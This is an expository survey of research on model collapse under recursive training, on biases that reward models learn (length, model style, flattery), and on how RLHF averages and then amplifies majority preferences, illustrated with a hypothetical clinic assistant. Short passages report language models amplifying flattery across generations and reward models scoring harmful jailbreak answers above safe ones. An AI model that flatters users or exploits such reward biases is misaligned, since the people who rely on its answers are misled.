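Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, and the accompanying decline in quality, when models train repeatedly on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues showed this loss in language models in the best-known report, published in *Nature* in 2024. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models on their own logic expressions, whose correctness is easy to check. The outputs stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed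 the loss of variety without stopping it.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss in a model that predicts each word from the two before it, which is simple enough for the loss to be counted exactly. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model trained on a text of the same length. Le counted how many of the first text's rare words, those outside the thousand most common, were still present twelve generations later.

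| Training text in each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier texts kept | 100% |

Random sampling of words accounted for the losses to within three percentage points. The result in the last row is guaranteed because the original text always stays in the training data, but even in that case the model became somewhat worse at predicting human text.

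With 10 percent fresh text, the fresh part alone contained only 15 percent of the rare words, but the models kept 49 percent, because each generation also copied words that earlier fresh text had supplied. If fresh text supplies a fraction φ of rare items, and copying preserves a fraction σ of the others that the previous model had, the level settles at

φ / (1 − (1 − φ) · σ)

With φ at 0.15 and σ at 0.8, this is 0.47. Fresh data therefore stop the decline, but below the starting level.

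### When real data are enough

*Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, the error on new cases grows without limit if each round's synthetic data replace the previous round's. The error stays bounded if developers keep all the data.

A bounded error can still be permanent. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that when synthetic data make up a fixed fraction p of the mix, unlimited data still leave an error of the order of

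p² × (squared mismatch between real and synthetic data)

This is the same error floor that a biased teacher produces, scaled down by the teacher's share of the labels. A schedule with two separate stages removes the floor, so the way developers combine the data matters as well as the amount. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that Barzilai and Shamir found in 2025 that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

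These results assume that the truth stays the same. Le also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, each of whom had a 0.4 probability of moving between generations. When 30 percent of the text was fresh, models that continued from their predecessor's parameters gave an outdated city for 21 percent of people, compared with 8 percent for models that restarted from the original pretrained parameters. If the clinic changed its privacy policy, a model trained on the assistant's old letters could keep learning the old policy.

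### Where the chain ends up

Whether each generation restarts or continues matters for preferences too. If every round restarts from the same pretrained model and trains on the previous round's output, the fine-tuning formula becomes

final amount = starting amount + (retained share)ⁿ × (amount in the original feedback − starting amount)

The change people asked for fades with repeated training. A component with a retained share of 0.63 per round keeps only a tenth of that change after five rounds, and the model returns to its pretrained behaviour. If the pretrained model already kept diagnoses out of subject lines, repeated training would restore that behaviour.

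*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) draws on a theorem about human learners. If each Bayesian learner in a chain learns from the previous one's output, the learners converge on the assumptions they started with. Guo and colleagues tested this idea with two seven-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They started every generation from the same pretrained model and trained it on up to 50,000 passages generated by its predecessor.

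After ten generations of training LLaMA-2 on model outputs, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions retained 32 percent of its original variety, measured as entropy, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43 percent as regular forms replaced them, starting with the rarest. By the third generation "wringed" was replacing "wrung", while "went" mostly survived all ten.

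Rarity explains only part of the loss. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, tracked 17 features of style and grammar in five smaller models. In GPT-2, question marks fell by 92 percent over ten rounds, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126 percent. Across the models, a feature's decline correlated more strongly with the number of nested grammatical relations it requires (rank correlation 0.54) than with its frequency (0.23). Exclamation marks were one exception, since they require no such relations but almost disappeared from GPT-2's text. Still, the result fits the distinction between components that are small and components that are hard to learn.

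### Feedback written by models

Developers also use models as raters. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges pairs of responses, often against a written set of principles, and its choices replace human ones in training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", so switching to AI feedback trades random errors for systematic ones. This is only a tendency, since human raters also share biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

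One such bias is towards the model's own style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found it in six families of language models that revised their text using their own feedback. The revisions made the text more fluent but did not necessarily improve what they were meant to improve, such as translation quality. Larger models showed less of this bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

A language model instructed to reward variety may still fail to preserve it. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), one model judged another and rewarded it for solving mathematics problems in different ways. The variety of approaches fell by 18 percent according to that judge, but by 38 percent according to a different judge not used in training. The experiment covered a single training run, without successive generations. *DIVE* (2025) reports that the loss of variety accumulates when preference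 training runs in rounds, and tries to counter it by generating more candidate responses and reusing data from every earlier round.

The judge's criterion also matters, because selecting for familiar text speeds up the loss while selecting for text that communicates its content slows it. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's outputs that the model itself rated most probable, 5 percent of rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57 percent with a random half. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on three tasks, including whether a reader could answer questions from it, and kept the highest-scoring 70 percent. Irregular verb forms then fell by 15 percent instead of 43. Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences.

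*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of how preferences change over generations of models. The researchers gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. When each generation restarted from the initial model and simply imitated those outputs, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In 270 runs with generated documents, the trait clearly increased in only 12.

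Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In every pair, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. When each generation continued from the last, traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The text stayed fairly coherent, but sentences became much shorter. Restarting each generation from the initial model mostly removed the effect. Because the experiment fixed the preference for newer outputs in advance, it shows what a consistent bias can do over several rounds but doesn't measure how often real judges have one.

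*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of repeated training in which people's tastes drift towards what they see. Users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, and the next model trains on those picks. If selection raises the odds of one kind of output by 10 percent per round, fifty rounds raise them more than a hundredfold. Without other data, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually displaces all the rest. With enough reference data in every round, the system settles on the same stable mix of outputs whatever mix it started with. The proofs assume that each model learns its training distribution exactly, though small tests with image models and GPT-2 agreed with the proofs' predictions.

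None of these experiments followed a narrow correction through several generations of model judges, so the evidence for the clinic's rule still comes from regression. Suppose the clinic keeps its human ratings as half of the labels in every round and trains each model from zero by ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. In the long run, its models would retain 5 percent of the subject-line correction and 83 percent of the raters' preference for longer letters.

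## What reward models learn from human comparisons

The eigenvalues in the clinic's examples are invented. They make the preference for longer letters a hundred times easier to learn than the subject-line rule, and the forecasts for both depend on that ratio. Researchers have tested whether reward models learn in such an order by measuring how quickly they fit different preferences. They have also checked how trained reward models judge comparisons that were not in their training data.

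### Preferences that are easy to tell apart

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) gave an early mathematical account of the order in which models learn preferences. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their data were short statements that express or contradict a persona, such as agreeableness or a religious belief, with 500 of each. The prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement, and the preferred answer is "Yes" if the statement expresses the persona and "No" otherwise.

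A language model turns each statement into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, before it answers. For some personas the two kinds of statement have hidden states that lie far apart, and for others they overlap. Im and Li call this separation the preference's distinguishability, and measure it as the distance D between the two averages. If only the model's last layer trains, then with high probability, after t steps,

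change in the weights ≤ constant × step size × t × D / √d

where d is the length of the list. This is only an upper limit, so it cannot prove that distinguishable preferences are learned faster. A second theorem comes closer. If each kind of statement forms a tight enough cluster, the model's boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards a near-optimal one at a rate at least proportional to D.

The result fits the retained-share formula. When only the last layer is trained, the kernel is fixed, and a preference behaves roughly like a component with an eigenvalue of D²/4. D is squared because a larger separation moves the weights faster and also makes each weight change affect the output more. The model should therefore learn a preference with twice the distinguishability about four times as fast.

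Several preferences usually train together and compete. Let b_i be the arrow from the average "No" hidden state to the average "Yes" one for preference i, and let b̄ be the mean of these arrows. The first training step follows b̄, so what it does for preference i is proportional to

b̄ · b_i

Suppose two preferences have arrows at right angles, one of length 4 and one of length 1. Their products are 8 and 0.5, so the first step improves the model sixteen times as much on the first preference as on the second. If the shorter arrow points partly against the longer one, its product can be negative, in which case the first step makes the model worse on the second preference.

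Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on five personas that varied in how distinguishable they were. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". It fell second slowest for willingness to build an AI with different goals, which a developer might care about more than either. When they trained two personas at once, the model learned the higher-priority one faster, and the gap was larger when the priorities were further apart. The order was the same when they trained all the model's parameters, and Mistral-7B behaved similarly.

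Yes-or-no questions about single sentences are much tidier than choices between two long answers. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used data closer to ordinary preference comparisons. They sorted pairs of responses into three groups by the gap between the ratings language models had given them, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. When trained on large-gap pairs, the model's loss fell faster, and it ranked more pairs correctly and gave better answers than when trained on small-gap pairs.

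About half of the pairs had a gap of less than one point, so the slow group is a large part of the data. When Pang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the better response in the small-gap pairs, instead of comparing the two, its answers improved. These pairs, which developers often discard as noise, therefore held useful information that the model had not learned from the comparison loss.

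A comparison can have a large rating gap but low distinguishability, meaning that raters think one response is much better but the model represents the two similarly. For example, the clinic's raters take four points off a letter that reveals the diagnosis to a shared account. That letter may differ from the better one by only three words in the subject line, and the model may represent the two almost identically. Sorting by rating gap would class this comparison as easy, but the model could still be slow to learn the rule behind it.

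### What a reward model stores

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured what finished reward models had learned as a general rule and what they had only memorized, which learning speed does not show. It used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who rated responses from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of the other collection, Community, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, who picked the best of four responses by a single model.

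For each collection, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets, built on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept all of one person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from one pair and use them on another. Their measure adapts Feldman's definition of memorization to comparisons:

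memorization of a pair = average probability given to the rater's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was left out

A pair's memorization score is the probability that reward models give the rater's choice after training on that pair, minus the probability they give it without that training. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, the score is 0.65, and the models have memorized the answer. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is only 0.05, and the models are applying a rule they learned elsewhere. Most pairs were of this second kind, and few were strongly memorized.

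To find out what sets the two kinds apart, Verhoeven and colleagues described every response by 84 features, from word counts to whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' records, such as which model wrote the response. A small network then predicted the reward models' performance on each pair from the differences between the two responses. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution to that prediction on PRISM.

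| Group of features | Pairs in training | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the rater preferred the chosen one | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The models fitted training pairs very closely when the rater had a strong preference, but on new pairs they were hardly any better at predicting strong preferences than weak ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. A gap of one point gives a loss of 0.31 and a gap of three points gives 0.05, so widening the gap on easy pairs reliably lowers the total loss.

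They call this a misallocation and argue that a good reward model would do the reverse, handling obvious cases with general rules and using its memory for close and controversial ones. Leaving obvious cases to rules is hard to dispute, since storing a case that a rule already covers gains nothing. Whether close cases are worth storing depends on what a weak preference means. A rater who scores two letters 61 and 60 might well reverse the scores the next day, and a model that stored that choice would be storing something close to random. Storing a close case helps only if there is a reason for the small difference, and the results of Pang and colleagues suggest that there sometimes is.

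The method may also explain part of the effect. On PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each preference. On Community, it did not, and strength was still the leading predictor. However, Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate strength on Community from how different people answered the same prompt.

The shortcuts are easier to interpret. On PRISM, the reward models learned to favour responses from particular language models, although they were not told which model had written each response. People largely favoured the same language models, so this shortcut is a fair guess on average, but it fails when a weaker language model gives the better answer. The reward models judged these cases moderately well if they had trained on them, and badly otherwise.

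On Community, every response came from the same model, so this shortcut was unavailable. There the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but unlike the others, nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models had apparently learned some trace of that round in the prompts and choices, which is useless for judging anyone else's preferences.

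Length and compliance, by contrast, influence reward models more on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. When the rater had chosen the longer or more complex response, the models usually predicted that choice without having seen the pair. When the rater had chosen the shorter one, they tended to predict it correctly only by memorizing the pair. In some of the most heavily memorized pairs, the chosen response was a single word. The models also easily predicted preferences for responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal.

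In the clinic, a reward model might therefore memorize the rating of every good short letter in its training data and still score the next good one too low.

These models are small and were trained with adapters, which adjusted about 2 percent of the parameters. Earlier research suggests that training with adapters causes less memorization than full training, so a fully trained model might memorize more. But Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately made three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one (65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community, against 63 and 69 at the end). A developer who stopped after one pass would see less memorization. A shorter version of the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but it does not show what happens in models many times larger.

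The score for any single pair is noisy because the held-out average uses only five runs. The features explain 39 percent of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community, but these associations have not been shown to be causal. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, decided which responses complied or refused. The data on length and authorship are more reliable because software counted the words and the dataset recorded the authors.

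### Why a liking for length lasts

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer response is chosen 56 to 63 percent of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data amplify this mild preference into a strong link between length and score.

The raters' tilt toward longer letters matters so much because it affects far more comparisons than the subject-line penalty does. Suppose the clinic's raters choose the longer letter 60 percent of the time. In a thousand comparisons, the longer letter wins 600 times and loses 400, a net of 200. The subject-line penalty can affect only about ten of the thousand. At four points, it decides nearly all of those, for a net of just under ten. If the model already has one feature for length and one for the subject-line rule, the first training step moves its weight on length about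 twenty times as far as its weight on the rule. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters' preference for length is worth only 0.4 points, a tenth of the penalty.

The rule's weight is also learned more slowly, because only one comparison in a hundred bears on the rule. It needs at least a hundred times as many steps as the other feature's weight to cover the same fraction of the distance to its final value. The eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 invented for the clinic example are therefore about right for these frequencies, unless the model represents one of the two features much more strongly than the other.

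Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what happens in the long run. They analyse DPO for a model with fixed features and small score differences, where it amounts to a simple regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. Take just two features, quality and length, and scale them so that the average squared difference in each is 1. Let m_Q and m_L be the average amounts by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The first step changes the weight on length in proportion to m_L. With unlimited data and training, their general solution reduces to

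final weight on length ∝ (m_L − ρ · m_Q) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose m_Q is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3. If raters care only about quality, but good letters tend to be longer, then the chosen letters are longer by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average, so the model starts to reward length at the first training step. Further training removes that reward, because quality explains all the choices. Some of it remains if training stops early. Some also remains if the model recognizes quality only imperfectly, because length then helps it predict quality.

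If the raters credit length for its own sake, m_L is higher than quality can account for. When m_L is 0.3, the final weight on length is 0.16, compared with 0.45 on quality. Stopping early, training for longer or collecting more ratings would not remove the weight on length. More ratings would not help because the formula contains only averages over the kind of comparison the clinic collects, and these do not depend on the number of comparisons. A different kind of comparison could lower the weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features such as length, with each response marked as the winner half the time.

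A reward model's average accuracy can hide a bias toward elaborate answers. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on a widely used preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model chose the correct answer 87.6 percent of the time when it had the more elaborate style and 70.6 percent when the styles matched. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 42.4 percent, which is worse than guessing.

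They then retrained the model on the same pairs, weighting each pair according to its effect on the benchmark. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6 percent, in the misleading cases and fell by 14 points in the cases where style helped. The overall average barely changed. The preference data therefore contained enough information to train a model that relied less on style, though Wang and colleagues needed the benchmark's correct answers to find the weights.

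A developer without such a benchmark usually checks a reward model against further choices by the same raters, and a model can score well on that check by using shortcuts. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ten language models trained on a standard set of comparisons all scored below 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84. Some of that gain may reflect real quality and some may reflect the raters' habits, but agreement with the raters doesn't show how much comes from each.

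Length is also simple in a literal sense, since much of its effect lies along one direction in a reward model's internal representations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this direction by taking the average difference between the representations of long and short correct answers. Removing it greatly reduced the effect of length on the choice between correct and incorrect answers, with little harm to accuracy. The same method worked for a bias against expressions of doubt, but it did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the style of certain language models. So errors that are not simple in this sense can also survive training, and they are harder to remove.

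Reward models trained on different data still use length as evidence of quality, but the raters or curators determine whether the models favor longer or shorter answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. The oldest model preferred the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models marked down longer answers in mathematical reasoning.

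If the clinic corrected for length alone, its reward model might rely more on other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that these would most likely be flattery and expressed confidence, because both also correlate with the responses people choose. The model could then favor letters that sound sure of the diagnosis instead of letters that are merely long.

### Larger models and written reasoning

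A preference for length applies to every letter, but other preferences, such as the clinic's wish for simpler wording in letters to patients, depend on the context. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests such cases. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in traits such as formality, detail and technicality, and then four prompts, each of which made one of the responses the best. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

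A scorer that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because whichever response it scored higher would be correct for one prompt and wrong for the other. It would pick the best of four responses a quarter of the time. The best conventional reward model, with eight billion parameters, had learned a good deal about context but still made many errors. It got 70 percent of the pairs right and picked the best of four responses 49 percent of the time.

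Size helped less than one might expect. When asked to rank the responses, Qwen3-235B, a general language model with nearly thirty times as many parameters as the reward model, scored 69.8 percent on pairs and 49.3 percent on the best of four. When Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways, the large model ranked the four responses in the same order all three times in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the reward model. But a large model with no training as a judge is a weak test of scale, and stronger models now exist. Language models also generated all the prompts and responses, so real users' wishes might be easier or harder to infer.

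Another approach is to have the judge reason before it decides. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes generative reward models, which write a rationale along with their choice instead of only producing a score. Developers have mostly tried to improve these models by making the rationales longer. The paper argues that different tasks need different kinds of reasoning, which a fixed format ignores. In principle, a written rationale could help the clinic, because a judge that lists what matters in a letter might notice that the patient shares an account.

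However, written criteria can bring the length problem back. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on models trained against checklists. Criteria for what a response should include carried 90 percent of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. The writer of a checklist for the clinic would have to think to add an item for what must be absent from the subject line.

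The prompts in RMGAP also state what the reader needs, whereas the clinic's prompt might contain only a field in the patient's record showing a shared account, with no hint that it matters for the subject line. A reward model would have to detect the field and have already learned the rule. Zhou and Li's test measures something closer to detecting the field.

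## How disagreement between people is averaged and then amplified

Some patients' dislike of the word "battle" is easy to learn, but it can disappear even if the clinic has unlimited ratings and a reward model that fits them as well as any model could. This loss comes from combining many people's choices into one score, not from spectral bias. Training a language model to maximize that score then makes the loss much larger.

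### Preferences that depend on the person

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, and so is the rater's purpose if a dataset mixes comparisons made under different instructions.

Dislike of the word "battle" depends on the patient, which makes it an interaction between the wording and the patient. A reward model that receives the letter but no information about the patient can learn only a main effect, which is one score for the word that applies to every patient.

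Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. If most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves most students a few lines of reading but deprives low-income students of advice on how to pay for college. A mention of the grant is about as easy to detect as the word "battle", so learning difficulty can't explain the omission.

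People want different things from AI systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by people in 75 countries for the PRISM project. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of the descriptions, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to give unpopular views. Some people wanted safety guardrails or a human-like manner, and others objected to them.

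The answers averaged only 40 words, so people who did not mention a value did not necessarily oppose it. The open conflict over guardrails is therefore better evidence of disagreement than the low percentages are.

### How one score combines many choices

Suppose a fifth of the clinic's patients dislike the word "battle". If the others don't mind it and choose at random between two letters that differ only in that word, the letter without it is chosen 60 percent of the time. The reward model then learns to avoid the word, as the minority prefers.

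The result changes if the other patients even slightly prefer the word, perhaps because they find it encouraging. In the table, the clinic compares three drafts, and each patient always chooses the draft they value more.

| Draft | Value to 80% of patients | Value to 20% of patients | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "battle" | 6 | −10 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 60% |
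| Curt | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 10% |

The plain draft has the highest average value, but the "battle" draft wins the most comparisons. The last column is each draft's Borda count, named after a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

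Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. When the loss is as low as possible, a slight change in one draft's score r_y can't lower it further. This requires

Borda count of draft y = average over the other drafts z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_y − r_z)))

The right-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for draft y. A draft with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the draft that wins most often in the data must also have the highest score. In the example, the "battle" draft's fitted score is about 0.7 points higher than the plain draft's.

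The strength of the minority's feelings does not affect this result. A draft's Borda count is also the share of drafts that each patient ranks below it, averaged over all patients. The minority puts the "battle" draft last, and last place counts the same whether the draft is worth −10 or 3.9 to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are. People may choose less consistently when they care less, which would leave some trace of intensity in the data. Halpern and colleagues show that even then, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, two populations can produce identical comparisons but differ in which response has the higher average value.

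The ranking also depends on which drafts the clinic compares. If there are four nearly identical curt drafts instead of one, the plain draft beats all of them every time, and its Borda count rises to 84 percent. The "battle" draft stays at 80 percent and falls to second place, although nobody's preferences have changed. It still beats every other draft head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such an option among the known failures of Borda's rule. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural problem for reward models. One remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

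Raters can exploit the rule too. In the version with four curt drafts, the majority could put the "battle" draft back in first place by pretending to prefer the curt drafts to the plain one.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A majority of 51 percent then counts as much as one of 99 percent. A vote for a single winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), at least two thirds of the raters accepted more than one response for 79 percent of the 107 prompts. Counting only the winners put response A ahead of response B, but counting every response that at least two thirds of the raters accepted reversed the order.

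### From 60 percent to 98 percent

Without a majority vote, the reward model's scores still reflect how divided people are. If 60 percent of patients prefer draft A to draft B, and these are the only two drafts, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and one can calculate the 60 percent from that difference. The language model that trains on those scores doesn't preserve the split.

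In the last stage of RLHF, developers look for response probabilities that give a high average score without moving too far from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y, π(y) for the new model's probability, and r(y) for the score. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Both averages are over the new model's responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

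At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. For that to be true of every pair of responses, the quantity

r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

must be the same for all of them. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = constant × π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

For two drafts, dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

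Under the Bradley-Terry formula, e^(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that a rater prefers A. Training therefore raises these odds to the power 1/β. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of A, the odds are 1.5. If the starting model is equally likely to give either draft and β is 0.1, the final odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the trained model gives the majority's draft 98 percent of the time.

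| People who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which has the same ideal solution. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*). In the example with three drafts, a lead of 0.7 points at β = 0.1 makes the "battle" draft about 1,100 times as likely as the plain one, if they start out equally likely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that with no penalty, the ideal model always gives the response with the highest Borda count.

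These figures describe the end point of training. Stopping earlier reduces the amplification and so protects a minority preference, but only because the model has not finished learning what the majority wants.

### What the starting model contributes

The result also depends on the starting model's odds. Suppose the starting model produces draft A 99 times as often as draft B, and 60 percent of people prefer B. At β = 1, the trained model still produces A 98.5 percent of the time, so the majority's preference has little effect. At β = 0.1, A's share falls to 63 percent. A stronger penalty therefore amplifies people's preferences less but keeps more of the starting model's bias.

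*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this problem preference collapse. If the starting model gives one of two responses a probability close to zero, training keeps it close to zero, so the model almost never gives that response even though some people prefer it. This happens at any fixed β, even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly.

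Such lopsided starting odds are common. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, each write two responses to every prompt, then compared the probabilities of the two responses. The starting models usually gave almost all the probability to one response, while the reward models divided it much more evenly. One possible reason is that the responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it tends to fall rapidly as the response gets longer.

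Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many responses. The ideal solution is then

π(y) = constant × e^(r(y))

which gives two responses the same odds as the reward model does. Applied to every possible string of words, this would also give some probability to nonsense, so Xiao and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty for responses that the starting model finds very unlikely. They measured the average divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. In the main comparison, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

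Most of the mismatch therefore remained. The correction also made the Llama model's responses more than twice as long on average and somewhat less predictable, which is often a sign of lower quality.

Slocum and colleagues take a similar approach. The KL penalty does two things at once: it keeps the model close to its starting point, and it encourages varied output. They give each of these its own strength, β for the first and α for the second. The ideal share of a response that a fraction p of people prefer over its only rival is then

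π(y) = constant × π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

In ordinary training, α equals β. Setting α to 1 preserves a 60 to 40 split, apart from the starting model's influence.

In tests with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method produced more varied responses for a given loss of quality than the usual approach of making each word choice more random. It also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had up to 128 attempts, because the attempts differed more. Ordinary training did better on easier problems. The best settings were between ordinary training and an exact match to people's preferences, since quality fell as α approached 1.

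### Why matching the split is not enough

A model that matches the population's preferences would suit someone who wants to see a range of views. It would do less for the clinic's patients, who each receive one letter. Suppose 60 percent want draft A and 40 percent want draft B. If everyone gets A, 60 percent are satisfied. If the assistant chooses at random in the same proportions, the satisfied share is

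0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

More patients in the minority get the letter they want, but fewer patients do overall. The assistant can satisfy everyone only if it knows which patient wants which letter.

A different voting rule doesn't solve this either. Instead of giving each response a single score, Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that do as well as possible against those of any rival model. This handles cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But if one response beats each of the others, Halpern and colleagues explain that the ideal solution without a penalty is to give that response every time, so a 60 to 40 split among people becomes 100 to 0 in the model's responses.

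If the clinic doesn't know who dislikes the word "battle", it can still find out that opinions are divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested these models on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on avoiding harm, without telling the models which was which. The results revealed the hidden mix of criteria, because the visible text explained only 53 percent of the variation in scores when they trained on both kinds of comparison, compared with 77 to 89 percent when they trained on one kind.

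A developer can then score each response by the low end of its range, which penalizes responses that some people rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of the prompts. With low-end scoring, that share fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The clinic could use the same method to choose the plain letter, which no patient ranks last, without finding out who objects to the other one.

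### Learning what one person wants

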